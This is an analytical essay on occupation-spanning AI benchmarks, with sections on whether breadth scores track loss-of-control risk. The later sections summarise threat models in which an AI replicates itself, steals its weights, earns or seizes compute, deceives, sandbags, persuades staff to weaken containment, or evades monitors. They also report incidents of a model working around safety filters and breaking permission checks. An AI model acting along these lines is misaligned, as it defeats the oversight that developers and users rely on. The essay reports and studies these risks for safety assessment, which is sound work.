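Their published results for GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, give a win-or-tie rate of 58 percent with both equal weights and GDP weights. The two rates match partly by luck, because large differences within categories cancelled out. In the health-care practitioner category, the rate is 53 percent if nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists count equally, but 28 percent with GDP weights. Registered nurses are by far the largest of the three occupations, and GLM 5.2 succeeded on only one of their five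 tasks.

GDP weights also produce odd results. The two personal-service occupations, concierges and recreation workers, have about 350,000 workers and get 3.9 percent of the weight, while health-care practitioners number 3.9 million and get 6.1 percent. Part of the reason is that GDPval counts concierges under real estate. Much of that sector's GDP is rent, and very little of it comes from concierges' work.

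The choice of weights matters more when they come from different countries. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each O\*NET task an AI agent could take over, then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. With the world's mix of jobs, tasks in which agents could take over at least a substantial part of the work make up 35.2 percent of working time. That share is 48.7 percent with the mix in high-income countries and 22.5 percent in low-income countries, where far more people work in farming, crafts and manual labour. A suite that uses US weights may therefore greatly overstate how much of the world's work a system can do.

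Weighting occupations by world employment instead of US employment fixes only part of this problem, because O\*NET describes how Americans do each job. A bookkeeper in a small Colombian town may do different tasks from one in Ohio.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also tried other ways of weighting tasks and occupations within countries, and the world figure stayed between 34.9 and 38.6 percent. The choice of rating model had a much larger effect, with the figure at 35.3 percent using one Claude model's ratings and 51.4 percent using the other's. These ratings are judgments about tasks rather than test results, but a lenient grader can probably also change a suite's score more than a different set of weights would.

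### Why pay is an awkward measure of importance

The wage an employer has to pay for work depends on how scarce the skill is, whether the job requires a licence and how well the workers can bargain, as well as how much good the work does. Care workers' low pay, for example, is hardly evidence that their work is unimportant.

Unpaid work has no wage bill. To account for it, *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), which chooses simulations of physical work for AI, combines each occupation's wages with the time people spend on everyday activities. A suite for office work could use a similar method for tasks such as filling in a tax return or planning a relative's care.

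Using mean rather than median wages also changes the estimated value of an agent's work. Zeinali and colleagues valued GLM 5.2's output at $74.19 per task with median wages and $85.57 with mean wages. The second figure is higher because a few high earners pull up the mean.

Pay also changes as automation spreads, so AI's success can lower a wage-bill score. Suppose that AI systems take over so much of occupation A that its mean pay falls by half, to $70,000. Its wage bill drops to $70 billion, and the wage-bill score for the three occupations falls from 0.51 to 0.44, even though the system is as capable as before. The score would also fall if pay rose in occupation C because people there do work that machines can't.

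Zeinali and colleagues recommend recalculating their results as wages, employment and GDP shares change. This keeps the weights up to date, but a reader who sees only the new score can't tell whether it changed because of the system or the economy. A second series of scores that uses one year's weights throughout would separate the two effects.

### How few tasks each occupation has

Any breadth score also contains error from the choice of test tasks, because another sample from the same occupations would have given a different result. For a system that truly succeeds at a rate *p* on tasks of a certain kind, the standard error of its score on *n* independent tasks is:

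standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the true rate in an occupation is 50 percent, an estimate from five tasks, the number per occupation in GDPval's public set, has a standard error of 22 points. With 30 tasks per occupation, as in the full set, the standard error is 9 points. For the overall average across all 220 public tasks, it is about 3 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The bars also have zero width when a system passes every task or none. This happens with GLM 5.2, which matched or beat the professional on all five tasks in each of four GDPval occupations. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval,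 which runs from 57 to 100 percent for five successes out of five.

With so few tasks, differences between occupations can come entirely from chance. The table below compares GLM 5.2's results in the 44 occupations with those expected if it had the same 58 percent chance of success on every task.

| Successes out of 5 | Occupations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.5 |
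| 3 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two columns are almost the same. GLM 5.2 may well be better at some occupations than others, but these results aren't evidence of it. Five tasks per occupation are too few to reveal even fairly large differences, and the AI judge that graded them sometimes disagreed with human experts. The first GDPval results came from the same public tasks, so some of the occupations where OpenAI reported weak results may also have had unusually hard tasks.

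This error affects the minimum most because the lowest score tends to come from an occupation where the system was unlucky. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 50 percent in all 44 occupations. With five tasks in each, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one occupation scores zero. With 30 tasks in each, the lowest score would typically be around 30 percent, still far below the true rate. On ORQA, GPT-5.4 got every question wrong for actuaries, sheet metal workers and game wardens, but the suite has only about four questions per occupation.

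The share of occupations in which a system reaches a threshold score has a similar problem. If passing an occupation requires 60 percent, the same system should pass none, but it would appear to pass half of them with five tasks per occupation and about 18 percent with 30.

For the same number of runs, adding new tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating the same ones. Miller considers a case where task difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. Repeated attempts can then remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the test. With five tasks, making three attempts at each instead of one would reduce the standard error from 22 points to about 17, while using 15 different tasks would reduce it to 13. If some tasks are related, such as several by the same writer, the true error can be larger than the simple formula gives. On one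 reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error corrected for this was three times the uncorrected one.

Uneven weights usually increase the error of the combined score. *GDPval* reports that workers in its occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. General and operations managers earn about 16 percent of that, so if occupations were weighted by total wages, the five public tasks for these managers would determine 16 percent of the score, compared with 2 percent under equal weights.

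Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the scores themselves if both systems attempt the same tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each task. This helps to rank two systems but doesn't show how good either is at a particular job. Reducing the standard error for a single occupation to 5 points would take about 100 tasks, or 4,400 for all of GDPval's occupations.

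## Whether breadth is distinct from general ability

Testing an AI system on the work of dozens of occupations takes far more time and money than giving it an exam. If the systems that do best in accounting also do best in law, nursing and every other field, a breadth score would only repeat the exam's ranking. *PACE* (2026) starts from a similar idea. Fixing faults in real software takes planning, coding and checking the code, which cheaper tests already measure, so a well-chosen set of inexpensive questions may predict how well an agent does.

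People with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the correlation between people's scores on two tests of mental ability averages 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists call what the tests share general intelligence, or *g*, though they disagree about whether it is a real faculty or only a statistical summary.

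### How many scores become one factor

Here are invented scores for four systems in three fields.

| System | Accounting | Law | Technical drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 15 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 25 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 30 |

The correlation is 0.95 between accounting and law, 0.99 between accounting and drawing, and 0.89 between law and drawing. Principal component analysis rescales the columns to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of them that captures as much of the difference between systems as possible. This sum, the first principal component, explains 96 percent of the variance here, so one number per system would be almost as informative as three. Factor analysis is a related method that assumes hidden traits underlie the scores and estimates how strongly each test depends on each trait.

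Item response theory also assumes a hidden ability, but it predicts the score itself. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With a slope of 1, a model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty, 73 percent when its capability is one unit higher and 88 percent when it is two units higher. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from a table of scores with many gaps, so the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and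 GPT-5 at 150.

### One large factor and what is left over

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's scores on different tests. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about three times out of four.

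Studies that look for a single factor usually find a large one. Besides Ilić and Gignac's, they include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. For comparison, Krakauer writes that a single factor explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores.

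| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

These percentages partly reflect progress over time. Later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, so any sample that spans several years will show high correlations. Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. But the later group has only four models, so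 the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

The number of factors found also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) where another found one. In *ReLE* (2026), which tested Chinese language models in 22 areas of ability, the average correlation between areas was only 0.26. If every pair of areas had that correlation, the first component would explain about 29 percent of the variance. Most of the tests in all these studies are exams or programming problems, so the studies are weak evidence about whether agents that are good at bookkeeping also tend to be good at planning events.

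Epoch AI also found a second component, much smaller than the general one and of borderline statistical significance. Models rank high on it if they do well at operating a computer or working in the simulated software firm of TheAgentCompany, but badly at video and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five were all Claude models, while the bottom five all came from OpenAI. It may matter more for occupation-spanning suites than its size suggests, because many of those suites test agents on work tasks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares scores in each field with the general index and finds that recent Claude models still score above the index in software, while their shortfall in mathematics has shrunk to less than a point.

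In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but most of the specific factors barely rose. Instruction-tuned models scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and lower on the one specific to a test of "soft" reasoning.

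Ranking the models by the general factor alone gave a similar order to the public leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But of the 40 or so models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent, only one was also in the top 1 percent by the general factor. A general score is therefore much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

Other studies suggest that general scores are less informative about some abilities than others. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most academic subjects stay close to a general trait, but mathematics and physics depart from it. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models understand images when they have to act on them. Its rank correlation was 0.59 with a test of graduate-level science and only 0.44 with a test of reading charts. However, its spatial-planning questions ranked 12 models much as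 a live test of physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.90. Tests of similar work can therefore agree closely even when a general exam predicts their results poorly.

### Why correlated scores can hide large gaps

In the invented table, every system scores 40 to 50 points lower in drawing than in accounting, yet the correlation between the two fields is 0.99. A correlation depends on how systems differ within each field and is unaffected by the field's average, so a factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that all the systems share.

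Gaps between tests are also large in real data. In Hardy and colleagues' sample, differences between benchmarks accounted for 43 percent of the variance in scores. Some benchmarks are harder than others for anyone, so a gap is evidence of uneven ability only if there is a common reference point. GDPval has one, because it compares each deliverable with a professional's, but the factor analyses don't.

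*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) measures abilities instead of occupations. Prunty and colleagues rated test questions by how much they demand each of 18 abilities, including working memory and understanding other people's mental states, and used the ratings to profile six AI systems. The systems' results varied more across abilities than across model families. They also asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities their work needs, and the answers converged on a shared core of abilities. Tests of many different office jobs may therefore overlap more in the abilities they measure than the job titles suggest.

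Some of the clearest weaknesses that models share are in tasks most people find easy. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam, from Google, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4 percent.

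Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

The exam is more useful for showing where models fail. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, although this share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A system with this weakness could review contracts well but misread a floor plan.

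An average can also hide inconsistency within a field. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests a model on each question in at least five wordings and calls the model's ability reliable if it always answers correctly, brittle if it sometimes does and absent if it never does. Of two models that both average 70 percent, one might answer 70 percent of the questions correctly in every wording, while the other answers every question correctly in 70 percent of its wordings. An employer could hand some kinds of work entirely to the first model but would have to check all of the second model's work.

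### How training on one kind of task breaks the correlation

The invented table could include a fifth system, E, that matches B in accounting and law but scores 75 instead of 15 in technical drawing because its developer trained it on thousands of drawings. Adding E lowers the correlation between accounting and drawing from 0.99 to 0.11, and the first component's share of the variance from 96 to 67 percent. One such system would change a larger table less, but several systems from developers with different priorities could have a similar effect.

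Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores usually rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on everything, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world and thinks developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence.

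In a deep world, a general score would predict performance even in occupations no developer had thought about. In a contingent world, it would predict performance well only in fields that developers had paid to improve, so a suite of commercially attractive occupations would make systems look broader than they are. Conversely, Epoch AI notes that specialised systems may get a low general index despite being very capable in their own field.

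### Averages without equal intervals

Even if a suite reveals real differences between fields, averaging its scores across fields may not be meaningful. Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences. A test score can show that one system is probably better than another at law, but not by how much, because gaining ten points may take a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another.

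Item response theory solves this problem only by assuming that the S-shaped curve in its formula has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that these intervals come from the curve rather than from the data. Other shapes can fit the scores just as well, and without the assumption, the data establish only the order of the models.

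Measuring capability in hours is also a problem, because equal increases in time may not be equal increases in capability. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If every extra minute were an equal step in capability, this one update would be a greater advance than all previous AI progress.

Without equal intervals, the choice of scale can determine which system gets the higher breadth score. Suppose one system scores 60 percent in both accounting and law, while another scores 95 percent in accounting and 20 percent in law. The first has the higher average in percentages, 60 against 57.5, but the second has the higher average in log odds, the scale item response theory uses, 0.78 against 0.41. Both scales keep the same order within each field, so if Lewis is right, neither average is a better measure of overall capability.

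The best reply is that a breadth score can count work instead of measuring capability. On the Remote Labor Index, a system at 40 percent has completed twice as many projects acceptably as one at 20 percent, whatever that implies about its ability. Evaluators can add such counts across fields once they have chosen weights. Lewis comes close to accepting this reply, since he considers economic measures the least bad. The reply works less well for rubric points, which a system can earn without finishing any task. It also doesn't justify treating a rise from 20 to 40 percent as the same gain in ability as a rise from 40 to 60.

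Some comparisons don't require a scale with equal intervals. If one system beats another in every field, it has the higher average with any positive weights and any scale that preserves order. Rank correlations, including Epoch AI's median of 0.73, also depend only on order.

### When a breadth suite adds information

A cheap exam can distinguish this year's leading systems from those of two years ago. It is much less useful for choosing between leading systems released within months of each other, because differences in training priorities matter more there. A suite that tests the relevant fields can help with that choice.

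A suite also measures how well systems do in each field, which no ranking can show. An employer who knew only that D was the best system in the invented table wouldn't know that it scores 30 in drawing. But once several systems have taken a suite, evaluators could estimate how hard each field is and use a formula like Epoch AI's to predict a new system's scores from its general index. Running the suite on that system would then add information only where its scores differ from the predictions, most likely because its developer had trained it heavily for some fields and neglected others.

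A suite needs enough tasks in each occupation to detect when a system's score there differs from the score predicted from its general ability. The five per occupation in GDPval's public set are too few. Even with 30, the standard error is about 9 points, so a score would have to be about 18 points from the prediction to stand out. Across 44 occupations, about two scores would be that far off by chance alone, and evaluators would need fresh tasks in the occupations that stood out to find out whether the differences were real.

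## Whether occupational coverage tracks the skills that matter for loss of control

An assessor who wants to treat a rising breadth score as a warning sign needs an argument that connects paid work to loss of control. It would probably run like this:

1. An AI system would need many kinds of competence to escape human control.
2. Most of these are skills that employers pay for.
3. Occupation-spanning suites sample those skills.
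4. A higher breadth score is therefore evidence of a higher risk.

The conclusion is modest, since a high score would only raise the assessor's estimate of the risk. It also has some support among writers on loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews several accounts of how people could lose control of AI. One of them, by Aguirre, places the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high intelligence and generality (the ability to work well across many fields).

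### What the threat models require

A threat model is an account of how a harm could happen and what it would take. Threat models for loss of control list abilities and tendencies rather than jobs. Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from the literature:

- agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out without help
- autonomous replication, the ability to create and maintain copies of itself
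- persuasion
- strategic deception
- situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as a test
- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward that developers use to train it
- goal misgeneralisation, or pursuing an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a more practical list, which besides agency and persuasion includes evading oversight, earning or seizing money and computing power, conducting cyberattacks, and doing AI research. In its assessment, current systems aren't yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, though evidence for all of these abilities is growing.

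Other work breaks one ability into steps. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests replication by having a model find an agent's files, retrieve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy files between machines, and get the copy running. The paper then combines the success rates. Its hacking tests start with knowledge questions and end with attack code that a program runs against a real target.

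There is no accepted way to combine these abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination would be enough for loss of control, and at what level. For the same reason, Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their eight properties into one estimate.

Even so, a plain average is clearly the wrong rule. A system needs every skill on a given route to loss of control, but it needs only one route. As a rough sketch:

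ease of escape = highest value, over all routes, of (lowest score among the skills the route needs)

Suppose a system scores 0.9 in hacking, 0.8 in running computers, 0.7 in finance and 0.3 in persuasion, and each route to loss of control is scored by the weakest skill it requires. A route that needs only hacking and running computers scores 0.8, and one that needs all four skills scores 0.3. The system's overall score is that of its best route, 0.8. Raising persuasion from 0.3 to 0.7 would leave the overall score unchanged, although the average of the four skill scores would rise from 0.68 to 0.78.

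### Routes that need few skills

AI research is probably the most important exception to the claim that loss of control requires many kinds of competence. A system that could do AI researchers' work might take over much of the design, training and testing of its successors. People would then understand fewer of the decisions, and faster progress would leave them less time to find problems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 experts from academia, industry, civil society and government broadly agreed on how such risks could arise.

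A system that was good only at AI research could build a broader successor. Breadth would then result from losing control over the research, and a breadth score would rise too late to serve as a warning.

Breaking into computers also takes a fairly narrow set of skills. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers agents that spread from one computer to another, either because somebody released them or on their own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used narrow technical skills to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, later investigated the incident.

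Persuasion alone might be enough to cause loss of control in some settings. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) analyses communication by an AI system that leads people to weaken its containment, oversight or governance. Such a system might need to convince only a few people at the company that built it, for example that a worrying test result came from a faulty test. The paper describes this threat as neglected.

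### What lasting independence would take

The Singapore Consensus reserves the term "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining control. An AI system that breaks into a company doesn't necessarily meet that definition, because after most intrusions people can still disconnect machines, change passwords and restore backups.

To stay out of reach, a system would need somewhere to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own weights, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and a lot of hardware. The post *Autonomous replication and adaptation* describes a system that would make money, for example through cybercrime or freelance work, use it to buy computing power, install more copies of itself, and overcome obstacles as they arose. METR (2024) uses "autonomous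 replication and adaptation" for the abilities to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new challenges.

Many of the skills that matter for loss of control are also used in ordinary business. An AI system would have to deal with suppliers, get past identity checks, keep track of money and coordinate its copies. It might also have to persuade people to do physical work. These needs are the best reason to think breadth of competence matters.

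The Remote Labor Index tests one of these steps fairly directly, since freelancing is a suggested way for a rogue system to make money. Claude Fable 5.2's results suggest that a system could already complete a good share of such projects. But the index supplies the brief and the files, whereas a rogue system would have to find clients, answer their questions and get paid without anyone discovering what it was. A larger operation would also be easier to notice, and companies that sell computing power could check who their customers are.

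A system could get around some of these needs. One that is very good at hacking might steal computing power instead of buying it, which the Singapore Consensus's phrase "earning or seizing" covers. A system with money could hire people with the skills it lacked.

A system might cause an irreversible loss of control without leaving its developer's data centre, where the company already pays for the hardware, electricity and repairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a threat model of this kind. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue a goal with moderate autonomy while hiding it from oversight. A system could meet all these conditions without being good at purchasing or sales.

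The claim that escape takes many skills is therefore fairly convincing for a system that has to survive on its own, but much less so for one that can stay where it is.

### Losing control by handing over decisions

These scenarios all involve *active* loss of control, in which the system works against oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee them effectively. Uuk and colleagues mention competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as possible causes, but leave passive loss of control out of their analysis.

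Economic breadth matters more directly here. Employers can't sensibly delegate work that AI does badly, so they can delegate more to a system that does acceptable work in 40 occupations than to one that does so in five. It would even be reasonable to weight occupations by wage bill or number of workers, because these show how much of the economy could come to depend on the system.

A breadth score would still measure only the opportunity to delegate work to AI agents. How much people delegate also depends on prices, laws and trust, and how much control they lose depends on whether they remain able to check the work and take it back.

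### Skills that employers don't pay for

Employers pay for some of the skills that appear in threat models for loss of control. Penetration testers break into computer systems legally, sales representatives persuade people, and system administrators install software on new machines. An agent with these skills could use them for its own purposes.

No job requires certain other skills, such as recognising that a task is a test of an AI system, or doing badly on purpose so that the tester underestimates the system. Self-preservation, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation aren't skills in the usual sense, and a developer wouldn't want more of them in a product. At most four of Uuk and colleagues' eight properties (agency, persuasion, replication and perhaps deception) have a reasonably close equivalent in paid work.

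Developers have started to test some of these unusual skills directly. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing a hidden side task without being detected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Skill at hidden side tasks would make an accountant a worse employee, but a suite that grades only the finished accounts would miss it.

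These skills could still improve along with ordinary ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that models with longer time horizons are better at evading monitors. A broad suite of office tasks might then give some indication of skills it doesn't test. But these models are also better at monitoring other models, so their effect on risk depends partly on who uses them and for what.

Direct evidence about these properties is weak too. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies on whether each measured the right property, covered all of it, and would apply outside the experiment. They gave no property their highest rating and rated most "weakly plausible", meaning the evidence supports the concern but has serious limitations. The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings provide little information about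 the best systems of late 2026.

Realistic tasks help an assessor only if they measure the right thing. A real property-management task is poor evidence about deception, even if the assessor chose an occupational suite because its tasks are more realistic than a contrived test of deception.

### Ability and inclination

A system could have every skill it needed to escape but never try, so Uuk and colleagues separate capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies to use capabilities in ways that undermine human control. The Singapore Consensus also treats propensities separately, as a question of how often and why systems use such abilities.

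Occupational suites measure capabilities almost exclusively. Experts grading a report can't tell whether the system would have hidden a mistake if it had expected nobody to check. A more capable system isn't necessarily more inclined to misbehave, and it may be better at understanding what people want.

Better behaviour doesn't always mean lower risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. This can happen because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom. If an older model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000 and does 100,000 tasks a day, it oversteps 100 times a day. A newer model that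 oversteps in one task out of 10,000 but does 10 million tasks a day oversteps 1,000 times, and each case may be more serious.

Breadth could also matter because a system that works well in many occupations will probably do more tasks and get access to more sensitive information, which gives the same tendency to misbehave more chances to cause harm.

Developers change their risk assessments because of how models behave. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also reported cases in which Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An occupational score would not have revealed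 the incidents or these cases.

### Which of the skills GDPval samples

The table matches skills from the threat models with the closest occupations in O\*NET and shows whether those occupations are among GDPval's 44. The matches are rough, and another assessor might choose somewhat different ones.

| Skill | Closest O\*NET occupations | In GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Penetration testers, information security engineers | Missing |
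| AI research | Computer and information research scientists, data scientists | Missing, though software developers do some related work |
| Writing software | Software developers | Sampled |
| Copying itself to new machines and keeping the copies running | Network and computer systems administrators | Missing, though the sample has computer and information systems managers |
| Earning and managing money | Financial managers, accountants, sales agents | Sampled through documents |
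| Buying computing power | Buyers and purchasing agents | Sampled, but without live negotiation |
| Persuasion | Sales representatives, sales managers, lawyers | Occupations sampled, but without live conversation |
| Planning and running long projects | General and operations managers, project management specialists | Sampled through plans and reports |
| Deception and evading oversight | None; compliance officers and private detectives mostly try to expose it | Missing |
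| Situational awareness | None | Missing |
| None of the above | Registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges, recreation workers, film and video editors | Sampled but mostly irrelevant |

*GDPval* best covers the business skills that a system would need to survive on its own. Its coverage is weakest for AI research and computer intrusion, the two routes to loss of control that need the fewest skills. Both are poorly covered for statistical reasons: *GDPval* leaves out the catch-all category that contains penetration testers and information security engineers, and AI researchers are probably too few for their total wages to reach the top five in their sector.

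Even where GDPval samples a relevant occupation, that occupation barely affects the total score. A system that went from failing every software task to succeeding at all of them would gain only 2.3 points in total, which is less than the total's standard error on the public tasks. Sales counts eight times as much, although none of its tasks includes a customer who could resist persuasion.

Counting skills instead of occupations overstates how well a task suite covers the skills that matter for loss of control. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's public tasks involve 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills and 26 of its 41 general work activities. O\*NET's skills include persuasion and negotiation, but a written sales pitch could count as persuasion even if no one tests whether it persuades people.

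Other suites may match the threat models better. GDPx, SemiAnalysis's suite of tasks from commercially valuable fields, includes cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement. Commercial value and risk overlap in the second field because AI companies will pay a great deal for help with building AI. An average over all 11 fields would still mix these two with law and quantitative trading, so an assessor should look at each field's score.

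The scores would also have to come from models without the safety filters that block some tasks. Anthropic ran its main risk evaluations on Mythos 5.1 because the public version, Fable 5.1, has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. For some biology tests, it used an earlier version without safeguards against harmful requests, because refusals would have made the model look less capable.

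### What safety frameworks measure

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which say what abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Anthropic uses two thresholds for weapons and two threat models for autonomy:

- CB-1: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- CB-2: it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.
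- Autonomy threat model 1: it could take harmful actions of its own in a setting where people rely on it heavily and it has access to sensitive assets.
- Autonomy threat model 2: it could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also considered the first autonomy threat model applicable and the second not.

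Other frameworks have a similar structure, and none of them sets its thresholds by averaging over occupations. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

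Earlier frameworks gave more attention to replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks tracked it as a capability that would require safeguards. Replication probably depends on business skills more than any other route to loss of control does, so the frameworks' shift towards AI research has made occupational breadth less relevant to their thresholds.

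Some thresholds compare AI with workers, but only in a few highly specialised jobs. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached its AI research threshold because it hadn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and because the model wasn't close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. GDPval instead tests whether a system can match one ordinary professional in each of many jobs.

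A narrow threshold can still be hard to apply. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the AI research threshold either. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. With an estimate that close to 2, the decision depends on how much certainty Anthropic requires. But the dispute is at least about something directly relevant to the risk, and better measurements could help settle it.

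### Where system cards put occupational scores

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card has separate chapters on catastrophic risks and capabilities. GDPval-AA is in the capabilities chapter, under "real-world professional tasks", with AutomationBench and a test for legal agents.

The autonomy evaluations have headings for comparisons with human researchers, measures of how much AI speeds up research, the trend in a capability index, and external testing, but none for a task suite that spans occupations. Occupational scores could still affect the evaluations indirectly if the capability index includes them.

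Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts performance and safety in separate sections. OpenAI presented GPT-5.5's GDPval score as a sign of how useful the model is at work. These examples suggest that developers use occupational suites mainly as evidence of capability, but two companies are too few to generalize to the whole industry.

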